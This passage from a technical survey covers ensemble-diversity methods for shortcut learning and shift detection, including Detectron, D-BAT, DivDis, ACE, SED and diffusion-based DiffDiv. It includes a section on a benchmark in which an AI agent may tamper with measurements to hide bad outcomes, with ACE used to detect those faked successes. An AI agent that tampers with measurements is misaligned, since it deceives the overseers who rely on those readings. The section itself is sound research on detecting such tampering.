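Ginsberg and colleagues' method, Detectron, uses forced disagreement to test whether a classifier is likely to fail on new data. It trains further classifiers to match the labels on the source data but disagree with the existing classifier on a small set of new images. A high disagreement rate alone is weak evidence, because a large network can eventually learn to disagree on any small set of images. Detectron therefore compares this rate with the rate the same training produces on unseen images from the source distribution.

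The disagreement loss for one image is the cross-entropy between the new classifier's prediction and a uniform distribution over all classes except the original prediction *y*. With *N* classes and probabilities $p_c$, it is

$$\ell_{\text{dis}}=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq y}\log p_c.$$

With two classes, this is ordinary training on the opposite label. With ten classes, the loss is lowest, at 2.20, when the classifier gives *y* zero probability and the other nine classes equal probability. An almost flat prediction that still ranks *y* first has a loss of about 2.30, so switching from agreement to disagreement can lower the loss by only about 0.10. The loss also penalizes favoring any one of the other classes, so it suits a warning system better than a search for a second rule.

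The test first measures normal disagreement. It draws as many held-out source images as there are new images and trains up to five classifiers in turn. Each is trained to disagree with the original classifier only on images where no earlier one did. The test records the share of images on which at least one classifier disagreed, and repeats the procedure 100 times. It then applies the same training to the new images. If the share for the new images is higher than in 95% of the source runs, the test reports a harmful shift. A second version compares the uncertainty of the classifiers' average prediction instead of the share.

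Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method on 100 random samples from each shifted dataset. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The heart disease records come from patients in different countries. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each test detected the shift, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Data | New examples | Disagreement version | Uncertainty version | Best of seven other tests |
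|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97 | 97 | 42 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96 | 100 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37 | 35 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83 | 92 | 74 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24 | 45 | 15 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82 | 100 | 98 |

Ten tissue images were almost always enough to detect the shift. An ordinary ensemble's disagreement detected it in only 10% of those samples, so training the members to disagree was essential. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10.1 with ten images, where the best other test's result was within the margin of error.

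The result also shows that a network can easily contradict another on images from the new hospital while still performing well on source data. D-BAT could therefore easily have produced a wrong second model on Camelyon17, which supports the decision to use a weak penalty there.

Training for too long closes the gap between the two disagreement rates. In a test with 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the gap was largest after about 50 training batches. Both rates then approached 100% as the classifiers learned to contradict the original on individual images, including images from the source distribution. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when disagreement on source images reaches about 50%, and they also stop if validation accuracy falls by more than 5%.

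The same comparison could help diagnose a D-BAT member. A developer could train two second models, one to disagree on the real unlabeled set and the other on held-out source images, with the same disagreement weight and number of steps. If both disagree with the first model equally often, the disagreement probably comes from memorising individual images. A higher rate on the real unlabeled set rules out this explanation, but the cause could still be either a new feature or a reversed rule. Telling these apart requires labels or knowledge of the task.

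### A weight that puts source labels first

Ginsberg and colleagues set Detectron's diversity weight, λ, with a formula, so it needs no search. Suppose fitting one source label counts for one point and disagreeing on one new image counts for λ points. For *m* new images, they set λ to 1/(*m* + 1), so that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than fitting one source label. With ten new images, λ is 1/11, and disagreeing on all ten counts for 10/11 of a point.

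This rule also implies a limit on D-BAT's weight, though it appears in neither paper. D-BAT's weight multiplies an average over unlabeled images, and the source loss is an average over source images, so the same priority requires a weight below one divided by the number of source images. The limit is about 0.0000033 for Camelyon17, which has 302,436 training images, and about 0.0002 for Waterbirds, which has 4,795. For both datasets, Pagliardini and colleagues selected the largest weight they had tried below the limit. With only two datasets and weights spaced by factors of ten, this could easily be a coincidence, but the rule is a reasonable starting point for developers who have no labelled conflict inputs for tuning.

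A finding by Ginsberg and colleagues suggests why weak disagreement might improve accuracy when full disagreement would ruin it. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, they added classifiers one at a time and measured the original model's accuracy on the images that none of them had yet contradicted. This accuracy rose with each addition, which indicates that the first images to be contradicted were often ones the original model had got wrong. In a two-class task, contradicting a wrong prediction corrects it. A weak penalty on Camelyon17 may have changed mostly wrong predictions, which would fit the calculation that the second model was right in at least 74% of the disagreements. A stronger penalty would then have reversed correct predictions too.

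## Disagreement on selected or generated inputs

DivDis and D-BAT apply their penalties to every unlabeled input, including those on which all good rules agree. Benoit and colleagues found both methods highly sensitive to what the unlabeled set contains, and weakening the penalty reduces the harm but does not remove it. Later methods choose the inputs on which members must disagree. Some select unlabeled inputs on which good rules probably disagree, some use training examples that the ensemble tends to get wrong, and others generate images that combine features in new ways.

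### How ACE selects inputs

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a method for two-class tasks. Every head learns the source labels as usual. In each batch of unlabeled inputs, ACE selects those on which the heads come closest to contradicting each other, and trains the heads to contradict each other more confidently there. Small initial differences between the heads can thus grow into different rules.

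Two heads can disagree in two ways: the first predicts class 0 and the second class 1, or the reverse. For each of these patterns (*a*, *b*), the program computes the probability $p_1(a\mid x)\,p_2(b\mid x)$ for every unlabeled input and selects the $k_{ab}$ inputs with the highest values. Writing $S_{ab}$ for the selected inputs, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}+\sum_{(a,b)}\frac{\lambda_{ab}}{k_{ab}}\sum_{x\in S_{ab}}\big[-\log p_1(a\mid x)-\log p_2(b\mid x)\big].$$

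The expression in brackets is the ordinary classification loss with *a* and *b* as the labels for the two heads. The rest of the batch adds nothing to the penalty.

The developer sets the number of selected inputs by assuming a minimum conflict share, which Daniels and colleagues call a lower bound on the "mix rate". By default, the program divides this share equally between the two patterns. In a batch of 64, it selects 16 inputs for each pattern if the assumed share is 50%, and three for each if it is 10%.

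Suppose the batch contains the four photographs of cows and camels, and both heads predict mostly from the background, but the second head is less certain about the conflict inputs.

| Photograph | Head 1's probability of "cow" | Head 2's probability of "cow" | Head 1 "cow", head 2 "camel" | Head 1 "camel", head 2 "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Cow on sand | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
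| Camel on grass | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Camel on sand | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With an assumed share of 50%, the program selects one photograph for each pattern. It picks the camel on grass for the third column of probabilities and the cow on sand for the fourth. Training then makes head 1 more confident in the background rule on both photographs and moves head 2 toward the animal rule. The heads can still agree on the other two photographs.

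Unlike DivDis, the penalty also rules out flat predictions on the selected inputs, because a head that outputs 50% there incurs a loss of 0.69. The heads train toward fixed labels instead of each other's current outputs, so Daniels and colleagues could train them together without the instability that Pagliardini's group encountered with D-BAT.

### When the assumed share is wrong

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules brings ACE's penalty to zero whenever each pattern is at least as common in the unlabeled set as the developer assumed. As in the earlier calculation, the correct pair brings D-BAT's penalty to zero only at a conflict share of 100%, and DivDis's only at 50% if the labels are balanced. With unbalanced labels, the two rules can be independent, as DivDis requires, at a different share. For example, hair colour and gender are independent at a conflict share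 of 75% in Daniels and colleagues' version of CelebA-CC.

Training may not find the right rules even when their penalty is zero. Daniels and colleagues point out that an ordinary ensemble, which has no penalty, also gives the right rules the lowest possible loss. If the assumed share is far too low, ACE comes closer to this case, because the penalty covers few inputs and many pairs of rules satisfy it.

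If the assumed share is too high, the program has to select inputs on which the correct rules agree. With an assumed share of 50% and a true share of 10%, at least four fifths of the inputs selected for each pattern do not belong to it. Random variation between batches can cause the same error even when the assumed share is correct. If each pattern makes up a quarter of the unlabeled set, nearly half of all batches of 64 contain fewer than the required 16 examples of a given pattern.

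The default version also has a problem when one pattern is much rarer than the other. In CelebA-CC at a conflict share of 50%, dark-haired women make up 49% of the unlabeled photographs and blond men only 1%. A batch of 64 contains fewer than one blond man on average, but the default version would select 16 photographs for that pattern. Daniels and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which selects the most likely disagreements of either kind until it reaches the total. It worked better than the default version on the three unbalanced datasets and worse on the three balanced ones.

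To test the effect of a wrong assumption, they trained two heads on six tasks with complete correlation and varied the true conflict share from 10% to 100%. They averaged how well the heads had learned the intended and unintended rules, and compared the result with ordinary training. ACE with an assumed share of 10% was the best method at a true share of 10%, but did worse as the true share rose. With an assumed share of 50%, it was best at true shares of 50% and above and did poorly below that. Raising the assumed share gradually during training reduced the loss considerably. DivDis again had its best results at 50%, and D-BAT at 100%.

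On the three natural datasets (Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a version of MultiNLI-CC), ACE with an assumed share of 50% had roughly the best worst-group accuracy at every conflict share. The assumed share therefore seems to matter less on these datasets than on the artificial images.

D-BAT's low scores in this comparison partly reflect the settings. Daniels and colleagues gave each D-BAT model half the batch size and half the training epochs, and tuned every method without labels from the target data. This tuning gave D-BAT a diversity weight of 0.15 on Waterbirds-CC, 1,500 times the 0.0001 that Pagliardini's group had selected on the original Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues also suggest that the method itself contributes, because on tasks where neither rule is much simpler than the other, D-BAT's first model learns a mixture of the two, and disagreeing with a mixture does not isolate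 either rule.

### Estimating the share from the loss

Developers rarely know the conflict share, so Daniels and colleagues propose training with several assumed values and comparing the loss on held-out source and unlabeled inputs. The penalty is an average over the selected inputs, so it should stay low until the assumed share exceeds the true one. They choose the highest assumed share whose loss falls within the lowest 20% of the observed range. The signal was very strong on dominoes and moderate on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. However, they already knew the true shares and the test results when they set the 20% threshold. The procedure also takes many training runs.

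The same combined loss also helps decide when to stop training. For ACE, it correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy, while a lower loss on source data alone tended to go with worse test accuracy. The advice from Lee's group to tune on labelled source data therefore does not apply to ACE under complete correlation.

### Waterbirds with exceptions

Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds, in which the correlation between bird and background is incomplete. They used test labels to decide which head to score on birds and which on backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

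| Method | Birds, average | Backgrounds, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, assumed share 10% | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, assumed share 50% | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is within the reported variation, but on backgrounds it led by almost 18 points, so its two heads separated the rules much more cleanly. This matters if the developer does not know in advance which rule is intended. Lowering the assumed share from 50% to 10% reduced worst-group performance by 17 points.

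D-BAT did worse than ordinary training here, probably because of its large diversity weight. Training the first head on background labels instead gave the second head a clean background rule to contradict, and D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6%.

### Reversed rules and tampered measurements

Selecting inputs removes D-BAT's incentive to reverse a rule on recognised inputs, but it does not discourage reversal. In the earlier flash example, with an assumed share of 50%, ACE needs only one photograph for each pattern of disagreement. The animal rule and the reversed background rule both meet this requirement and incur the same penalty, so the outcome depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

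In this example, the procedure for estimating the conflict share would make the problem worse. The reversed rule keeps the penalty near zero even at an assumed share of 100%, while the animal rule does so only up to 50%. Choosing the highest share with a low loss would therefore favour the reversed rule. Daniels and colleagues list disagreement based on unrelated features as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations, along with its sensitivity to the assumed share. They suggest making the network's features for source and unlabeled inputs more similar.

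Reversal is a realistic danger in their last experiment, which uses a benchmark that Roger and colleagues published in 2023. Language models predict measurements of the results of an agent's actions. On trusted data, the measurements are always accurate. On untrusted data, which are also harder, the agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The rules "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements are positive" are therefore completely correlated on the trusted data, and the tampered cases are the conflict inputs.

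The agent tampers only when the outcome is bad, so the heads can disagree in only one way. Daniels and colleagues penalise only the absence of that pattern. The pattern also identifies the intended head without labels, since that head must be the one that predicts "bad" when the heads disagree. They assumed a conflict share of 10%, close to the actual share of tampered cases.

The researchers tested models with 350 million and one billion parameters on two tasks, one about a diamond in a vault and one about generated stories. On both, ACE separated real successes from faked ones better than DivDis, which beat the simple baselines. The best method was a probe trained to detect inconsistent measurements, which had an area under the ROC curve of 0.985 on the vault task and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault task. Unlike the probe, ACE used no measurements from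 the untrusted data, so it might still work against an agent that leaves no inconsistencies. The experiment does not show how well ACE would work without a good estimate of how often the agent tampers. Aligned AI, a company where two of the researchers work, partly funded the study, and a patent on the method is pending.

### Disagreement on hard training examples

Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED) does without an unlabeled set. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, by Alexander Rubinstein and colleagues, applies D-BAT's penalty to the labelled training data and gives more weight to examples on which the ensemble has a high loss. For example *n* in batch *B*, the weight is

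$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\ell_b\Big)^2},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the cross-entropy loss of the ensemble's combined prediction. Within a batch, the weight is proportional to the loss. The squared average in the denominator keeps all the weights low early in training, when nearly every example has a high loss. An image with twice the average loss has a weight of 0.5 when the average is 4, and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5.

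The full objective for *M* members and *N* training examples is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}+\frac{\lambda}{NM(M-1)}\sum_n\sum_{i<j}\alpha_n\,A\big(f_i(x_n),f_j(x_n)\big),$$

where $A$ is D-BAT's penalty for one input. Training treats $\alpha_n$ as a constant, so members cannot reduce the penalty by changing the weight itself.

Five members form 10 pairs and 50 members form 1,225, so to save time the program compares only one random pair in each batch. In slides from February 2025, Rubinstein describes this as an unbiased estimate of the sum over all pairs and calls the weighted penalty a "hardness-based diversification regularizer". The members also share a frozen image network, and only their last two layers are trainable.

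Because the penalty now acts on the labelled images, it competes with the source loss. According to the slides, models tend to disagree on images that show several objects, images for which one class is a subclass of another, and images from easily confused classes. One such image was labelled "cowboy hat", but some members predicted "comic book", which fairly described its style. Such a disagreement does little harm, but it is about which label to report, and the members may still use the same rule for recognising hats.

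*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) studies tasks where annotators disagree about the right label. It compares objectives that preserve disagreement between ensemble members with objectives that suppress it. Which kind worked better depended on the structure of the annotators' disagreement.

SED has a more basic limitation when the correlation is complete, because even the hardest training images are not conflict inputs. It can help when the source data contain a few exceptions to the correlation, because a member that relies on the background will have a high loss on them.

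The original Waterbirds data do contain exceptions. Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles of four on them, with the following worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Best member | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| D-BAT | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| DivDis | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| SED | 83.5 | 80.6 |

DivDis produced the best single ensemble member, while SED produced the best combined prediction. SED came close to or exceeded DivDis and D-BAT with less data, since those two methods also used the validation images as an unlabeled set. The DivDis score is almost 20 points higher than Daniels and colleagues measured on the same task, which shows how much such comparisons depend on tuning and implementation.

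### The source of the gains on ImageNet

Rubinstein and colleagues then trained ensembles on the 1.28 million labelled photographs of ImageNet and tested them on two harder collections. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them, and ImageNet-R contains artistic and other renditions of the same kinds of object. DivDis and D-BAT used ImageNet-R as their unlabeled set. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ensembles of five members. The best member is again the one with the highest test accuracy.

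| Method | Best member, ImageNet-A | Best member, ImageNet-R | Combined, ImageNet-A | Combined, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 37.9 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| Different seeds and training settings | 38.5 | 45.4 | 39.9 | 46.5 |
| DivDis | 35.8 | 40.8 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| D-BAT | 36.6 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 45.2 |
| SED | 38.3 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 48.7 |

SED had the best combined predictions on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. With 50 members, it reached 50.6% and 53.8% accuracy, compared with 42.5% and 48.5% for an ordinary ensemble with varied training settings. SED's best member was no better than the ordinary ensemble's best member, so the improvement came from averaging. On normal ImageNet photographs, SED's accuracy was 83.6%, about two points lower than the ordinary ensemble's.

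The ablations suggest that disagreement on hard examples accounts for little of this gain. In one, Rubinstein and colleagues varied how many of the five members the program used in each batch.

| Members per batch | Seconds per epoch | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 42.4 | 48.1 |
| 3 | 388 | 41.4 | 47.4 |
| 4 | 423 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 585 | 37.6 | 44.9 |

When all five members were included in every batch, SED did no better than D-BAT and worse than an ordinary ensemble, even though it still applied its weighted penalty to every pair. It had an advantage only when members were selected at random. Rubinstein and colleagues mention that random selection sometimes produces diversity and better performance even without a penalty. If only the selected members learn from a batch, each member trains on a different sample of the images, which is an old way to diversify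 ensembles. The published tables do not include random selection with a diversity weight of zero, the test that would show whether the penalty contributes to the advantage.

Two other ablations fit this explanation. In the first, the researchers used a pretrained network to select about 18,000 hard images in advance and encouraged disagreement only on those. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was 48.5%, compared with 48.1% for the adaptive weights, so how the hard images were chosen made little difference. In the second, they replaced the image network with a ResNet-18. SED and an ordinary ensemble then both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R, so the gain does not extend to every network either.

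Random selection also saves less time than the theory implies. Rubinstein and colleagues describe the computation needed for training as independent of the number of members, but with two members per batch, an epoch took 53 seconds for an ensemble of five and 2,189 seconds for an ensemble of 50. Using two members per batch was still much faster than using ten, which took 7,244 seconds per epoch.

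### A detector with one per cent accuracy

The penalty had a clearer effect on the detection of unfamiliar images. Rubinstein and colleagues score each image by

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\max_m p^m_c(x),$$

where *C* is the number of classes and $p^m_c$ is member *m*'s probability for class *c*. If every member is certain, the sum counts the different classes that the members predict. It is 1 when five members agree and 5 when each predicts a different class.

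SED was slightly better than D-BAT at detecting images of entirely new classes. With the same score, SED's area under the ROC curve was 0.977 on one collection and 0.941 on another, compared with 0.971 and 0.939 for D-BAT. SED did better at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs. On the most strongly corrupted ones, it reached 0.894, compared with 0.861 for the best ordinary ensemble.

The ensemble that detected corruption best classified only 1.0% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly. Its five members gave five different labels to almost every image, familiar or not, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 20%, by the counting argument in the previous section. The score still detected corruption because the members were somewhat more confident in their contradictory answers on corrupted images. Such an ensemble can detect corruption alongside a separate classifier, but its members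 misclassify normal images, which a search for a second rule has to avoid.

The weighting partly protects against this outcome, because the average weight falls when the ensemble's average loss rises, which weakens the penalty. But a large enough diversity weight can evidently overcome this protection. The ensemble that was best at detecting new classes had 82.9% accuracy, so the developer has to choose the diversity weight with the intended use in mind.

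### Searching for inputs by perturbation

Another way to avoid needing an unlabeled set is to modify existing inputs until they are useful for disagreement. Pagliardini and colleagues did this for a toy problem with two input coordinates, where either a single vertical line or a more complex boundary of several horizontal lines separates the classes. They created the unlabeled points with adversarial perturbations, changes calculated to alter a model's output. The first model learned the vertical line, and the second, trained with D-BAT on the perturbed points, learned the horizontal boundary.

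With two coordinates, a point has to move a visible distance before a model's prediction changes. It then lies in a region with no source data, where the two boundaries can differ. Pagliardini and colleagues instead used existing images for their main image experiments, and a short calculation shows why this kind of search is unsuitable for photographs.

Suppose a model's input gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over *d* inputs, so each entry has size $1/\sqrt d$. Changing every input by ε in the most effective direction changes the output by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. When *d* is 2, each input must change by 0.71 to change the output by 1. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 inputs, so each needs to change by only 0.0026, which is less than one step if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps.

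The search can therefore change a model's prediction for a photograph of a cow on grass without visibly changing the photograph. Two members can then disagree on the altered image by responding differently to an invisible pattern, without either learning anything about animals. Gradient penalties on raw pixels have the same weakness. A useful conflict input has to change something visible, such as the background, and leave the animal unchanged.

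Visibly changing the inputs isn't sufficient either. The 2026 method for satellite imagery described earlier trains its heads to disagree on blurred training images. A blurred image of a cow on grass still pairs the cow with grass, so the heads can disagree by recognising the blur. This is acceptable for that method because its purpose is to detect unfamiliar images.

### Images from a diffusion model

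Diffusion models can produce larger and more realistic changes. They learn to remove noise from images and can then generate new images from pure noise. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) trains a diffusion model on the source images, in which all the features are completely correlated, and uses its output as the unlabeled set for an ensemble. This method, DiffDiv, depends on the diffusion model combining features that never occur together in its training data.

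This happens only if training stops at the right time. Scimeca and colleagues tested this on ColorDSprites, a set of simple shapes that differ in colour, orientation, size and outline. They used a nearly perfect classifier to recognise new combinations and found three phases of training. Early on, many generated images fall outside the original combinations but do not yet resemble the data. In the middle phase, the images are realistic and some still combine features in new ways. Later, the model reproduces the training data almost perfectly and new combinations become rare. In this report's terms, the conflict share falls as the images improve.

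The researchers chose diffusion models trained for 100 epochs on the shapes, 800 on the UTKFace face photographs, and 1,200 on CelebA. They then trained ensembles of 100 networks with 3,000 generated images and compared five penalties. One is the mutual information from DivDis. Two reward distance from the ensemble's average prediction, measured by absolute or squared differences. The other two reward high cross-entropy or high KL divergence between pairs of members.

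They tested each member on real images in which the features vary separately, and took the feature it predicted most accurately to be the one it used. Without a penalty, all 100 members used the shortcut, which was colour for the shapes, ethnicity for UTKFace and pale skin for CelebA. The table gives the percentage of members that used another feature, first with generated images and then with real images in which the features were uncorrelated.

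| Penalty | Shapes, generated | Shapes, real | UTKFace, generated | UTKFace, real | CelebA, generated | CelebA, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4 | 1 | 6 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 6 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Absolute distance | 11 | 9 | 23 | 38 | 8 | 14 |
| Squared distance | 7 | 16 | 17 | 37 | 9 | 12 |

With generated images, absolute distance moved the most members away from the shortcut, an average of 14%, and mutual information moved the fewest, just under 3%. The order was nearly reversed for accuracy on images like the source data. Without a penalty, members averaged 100% on the shapes and 85.7% on CelebA. They averaged 91.6% and 85.7% with mutual information, and 78.4% and 65.9% with absolute distance.

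The test assigns a member to its most accurate feature even if that accuracy is low, so some of the members that left the shortcut may simply have become bad classifiers. Scimeca and colleagues also report how much the ensembles' accuracy on the neglected features improved. Mutual information gave the largest gain on the shapes, at 8.2 percentage points, squared distance on UTKFace, at 5.0, and KL divergence on CelebA, at 2.0. None of the penalties was best on both measures on all three datasets, and the comparison does not include D-BAT's loss.

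Scimeca and colleagues describe generated images as comparable to real ones because the resulting diversity was almost always within 5% of the diversity from real images. The table supports this better for the shapes than for UTKFace, where every penalty moved more ensemble members with real images. The number of generated images made little difference in their tests. However, an earlier paper on the same approach, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), reported a gain from using as many real disagreement images as training images, and attributed it to more complex features.

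Generated images also carry the risk of reversal. If a network can recognise them by small flaws, it can reverse the colour rule on generated images and keep using colour on real ones. The members would then look diverse during training but still use the shortcut when tested on real images. This could explain part of the gap on UTKFace, but not why so few members changed with real images, which lacked such flaws. A developer could check for reversal by training a classifier to separate generated images from source images, and by measuring whether members that disagree on generated images also disagree on the few real conflict inputs available.

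## What forced diversity costs in accuracy

In the diffusion-model experiments, the penalty that moved the most members away from the shortcut also lowered their average accuracy on source-like images. How much such a loss matters depends on whether the developer averages the members or keeps only one.

### Three accuracies

Papers on diverse ensembles report the accuracy of the average member, the combined prediction or the best member. A penalty can lower the average member's accuracy while raising the best member's. Suppose 20% of the photographs in a test set are conflict inputs. Four ordinary members all follow the background, so each scores 80%, and so does their combined prediction. With a penalty, one member learns to recognise the animal and scores 95%, another still uses the background and scores 80%, and two disagree in useless ways and score 60% and 45%. The average accuracy falls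 from 80% to 70%, although the best member now scores 95%. The combined accuracy could rise or fall, depending on which photographs the weaker members get wrong.

D-BAT's results on natural images show that averaging the members' predictions can help or hurt. Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of models using unlabeled images from the test distribution. On Waterbirds, the member with the higher validation accuracy scored 88.7% and the average of both members scored 87.5%. On Office-Home, the selected member scored 51.1% and the average scored 52.7%. The Waterbirds members were probably unequal in accuracy, so including the weaker one lowered the score, while the Office-Home members were probably similar in accuracy and made different errors. Both averages were still slightly better than those of ordinary pairs, which scored 85.8% on Waterbirds and 52.0% on Office-Home. D-BAT also stayed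 ahead of ordinary ensembles on both datasets as the ensembles grew to five members.

Each of the three accuracies can also be measured on either source-like or shifted test data. If one paper reports a drop in accuracy on one kind of data and another reports a gain on the other kind, they do not necessarily contradict each other.

### Ensemble error and spread

For tasks in which members predict a number, an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995 links the average member's error to the ensemble's. Let $y$ be the true value for one input, $f_j$ the prediction of member *j*, and $\bar f$ the mean of all *M* predictions. Then

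$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_j(f_j-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_j(f_j-\bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions around the mean $\bar f$. This follows from writing $f_j-y$ as $(f_j-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$, squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

Under the identity, increasing the spread reduces the ensemble's error only if the spread grows faster than the members' average error. The table shows three pairs of predictions for a true value of 10.

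| Predictions | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 and 6 | 26 | 25 | 1 |

In the second row, the members err in opposite directions and the ensemble is exactly right. The third row shows two identical predictions of 11 after adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other. This raises measured diversity from 0 to 25, but the ensemble still predicts 11. The change reflects nothing new learned by the members and makes each much less accurate on its own.

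### Learner collusion

By the same identity, training an ensemble to minimise the error of its combined prediction, which is called joint training, automatically rewards spread. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) found that joint training performed worse than training each member independently, even though it directly optimises the score that the developer cares about. On ImageNet, independent training beat joint training with all eight network designs tested, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 members had a combined accuracy of 68.1% after independent training and 62.7% after joint training.

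Their explanation is that members shift their predictions in opposite directions, as in the third row of the table, which they call learner collusion. To study it, they vary the reward for spread with a weight β:

$$\mathcal L_\beta=\bar E-\beta S=(1-\beta)\,\bar E+\beta E.$$

Here $\bar E$ is the average member error, $S$ is the spread and $E$ is the ensemble error. Setting β to 0 gives independent training, and setting it to 1 gives joint training. If two identical members shift by *c* in opposite directions, $\bar E$ and $S$ both rise by $c^2$, so the objective changes by $(1-\beta)c^2$. The shift raises the objective when β is below 1, leaves it unchanged when β equals 1, and lowers it when β is above 1, with larger shifts lowering it further. Jeffares and colleagues prove that for β above 1 the objective has no lower bound for squared error and essentially any other loss that can grow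 without limit.

A second result explains what pushes members apart as β approaches 1. For squared error, training with β is equivalent to training each member independently on an altered target, $y-\alpha(\bar f-y)$, where $\beta=1-1/(1+\alpha)^2$. If the ensemble prediction $\bar f$ is 11 and the true value $y$ is 10, each member trains toward 9 when β is 0.75 and toward 1 when β is 0.99. The targets therefore depend much more on the ensemble's current error than on the true values when training is close to joint training.

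Jeffares and colleagues looked for learner collusion in ensembles of small fully connected networks on four regression datasets. They raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, repeated each setting ten times, and took three measurements on test data:

- **Spread compared with ensemble error.** Spread stayed low for most values of β and then rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.
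- **Constant offsets.** They subtracted from each member's predictions its average difference from the ensemble, which leaves the combined prediction unchanged. Under joint training, this typically removed about half of the spread. The other half could come from genuine diversity or from offsets that vary between inputs.
- **Dependence on other members.** They removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random. The ensemble's error rose much more near β = 1 than elsewhere, as it should if members cancel one another's offsets.

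Offsets that cancel exactly do not by themselves make an ensemble worse, but the damage appears on new data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between training and test loss than independently trained ones. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a jointly trained ensemble may behave like a single model whose one prediction is only made to look like several, and so lose the protection against overfitting that real diversity provides. This account fits the result on one of the regression datasets, where test error hardly changed despite the large spread, apparently because a single feature carried almost all the useful information and real diversity had little to add.

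Most of the harm occurred near β = 1. For a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, an intermediate β gave the lowest test loss. The evidence is therefore strong against full joint training, but not against every mild reward for disagreement.

The researchers also tried to prevent learner collusion by leaving out a random subset of members from each training batch. Spread fell, but the members became weaker because each trained on less data, and the ensemble did not improve. SED's advantage, by contrast, depended on selecting members at random. Its members shared a frozen pretrained network, which may have made training on less data less harmful.

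### Small and large networks

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether member size determines the effect of forced diversity. They trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, usually with four members each. Their small networks were LeNet and ResNet-8, and their large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, DenseNet and WideResNet.

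They used four measures of diversity, all computed on the labelled training images:

- the variance of the members' probabilities for the correct class;
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each member's prediction and the average of the others;
- the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence among all members, which the satellite-image method also uses;
- the Jensen gap, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction.

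The Jensen gap extends the spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity to classification, and Jeffares and colleagues also define diversity this way. For each measure, Abe and colleagues trained some ensembles with a reward for it and others with a penalty. The table counts the ensembles whose combined accuracy was clearly worse than, similar to, or clearly better than an ordinary ensemble's.

| Members and training | Worse | Similar | Better |
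|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, reward for diversity | 12 | 7 | 66 |
| Large networks, reward for diversity | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Small networks, penalty on diversity | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Large networks, penalty on diversity | 40 | 78 | 37 |

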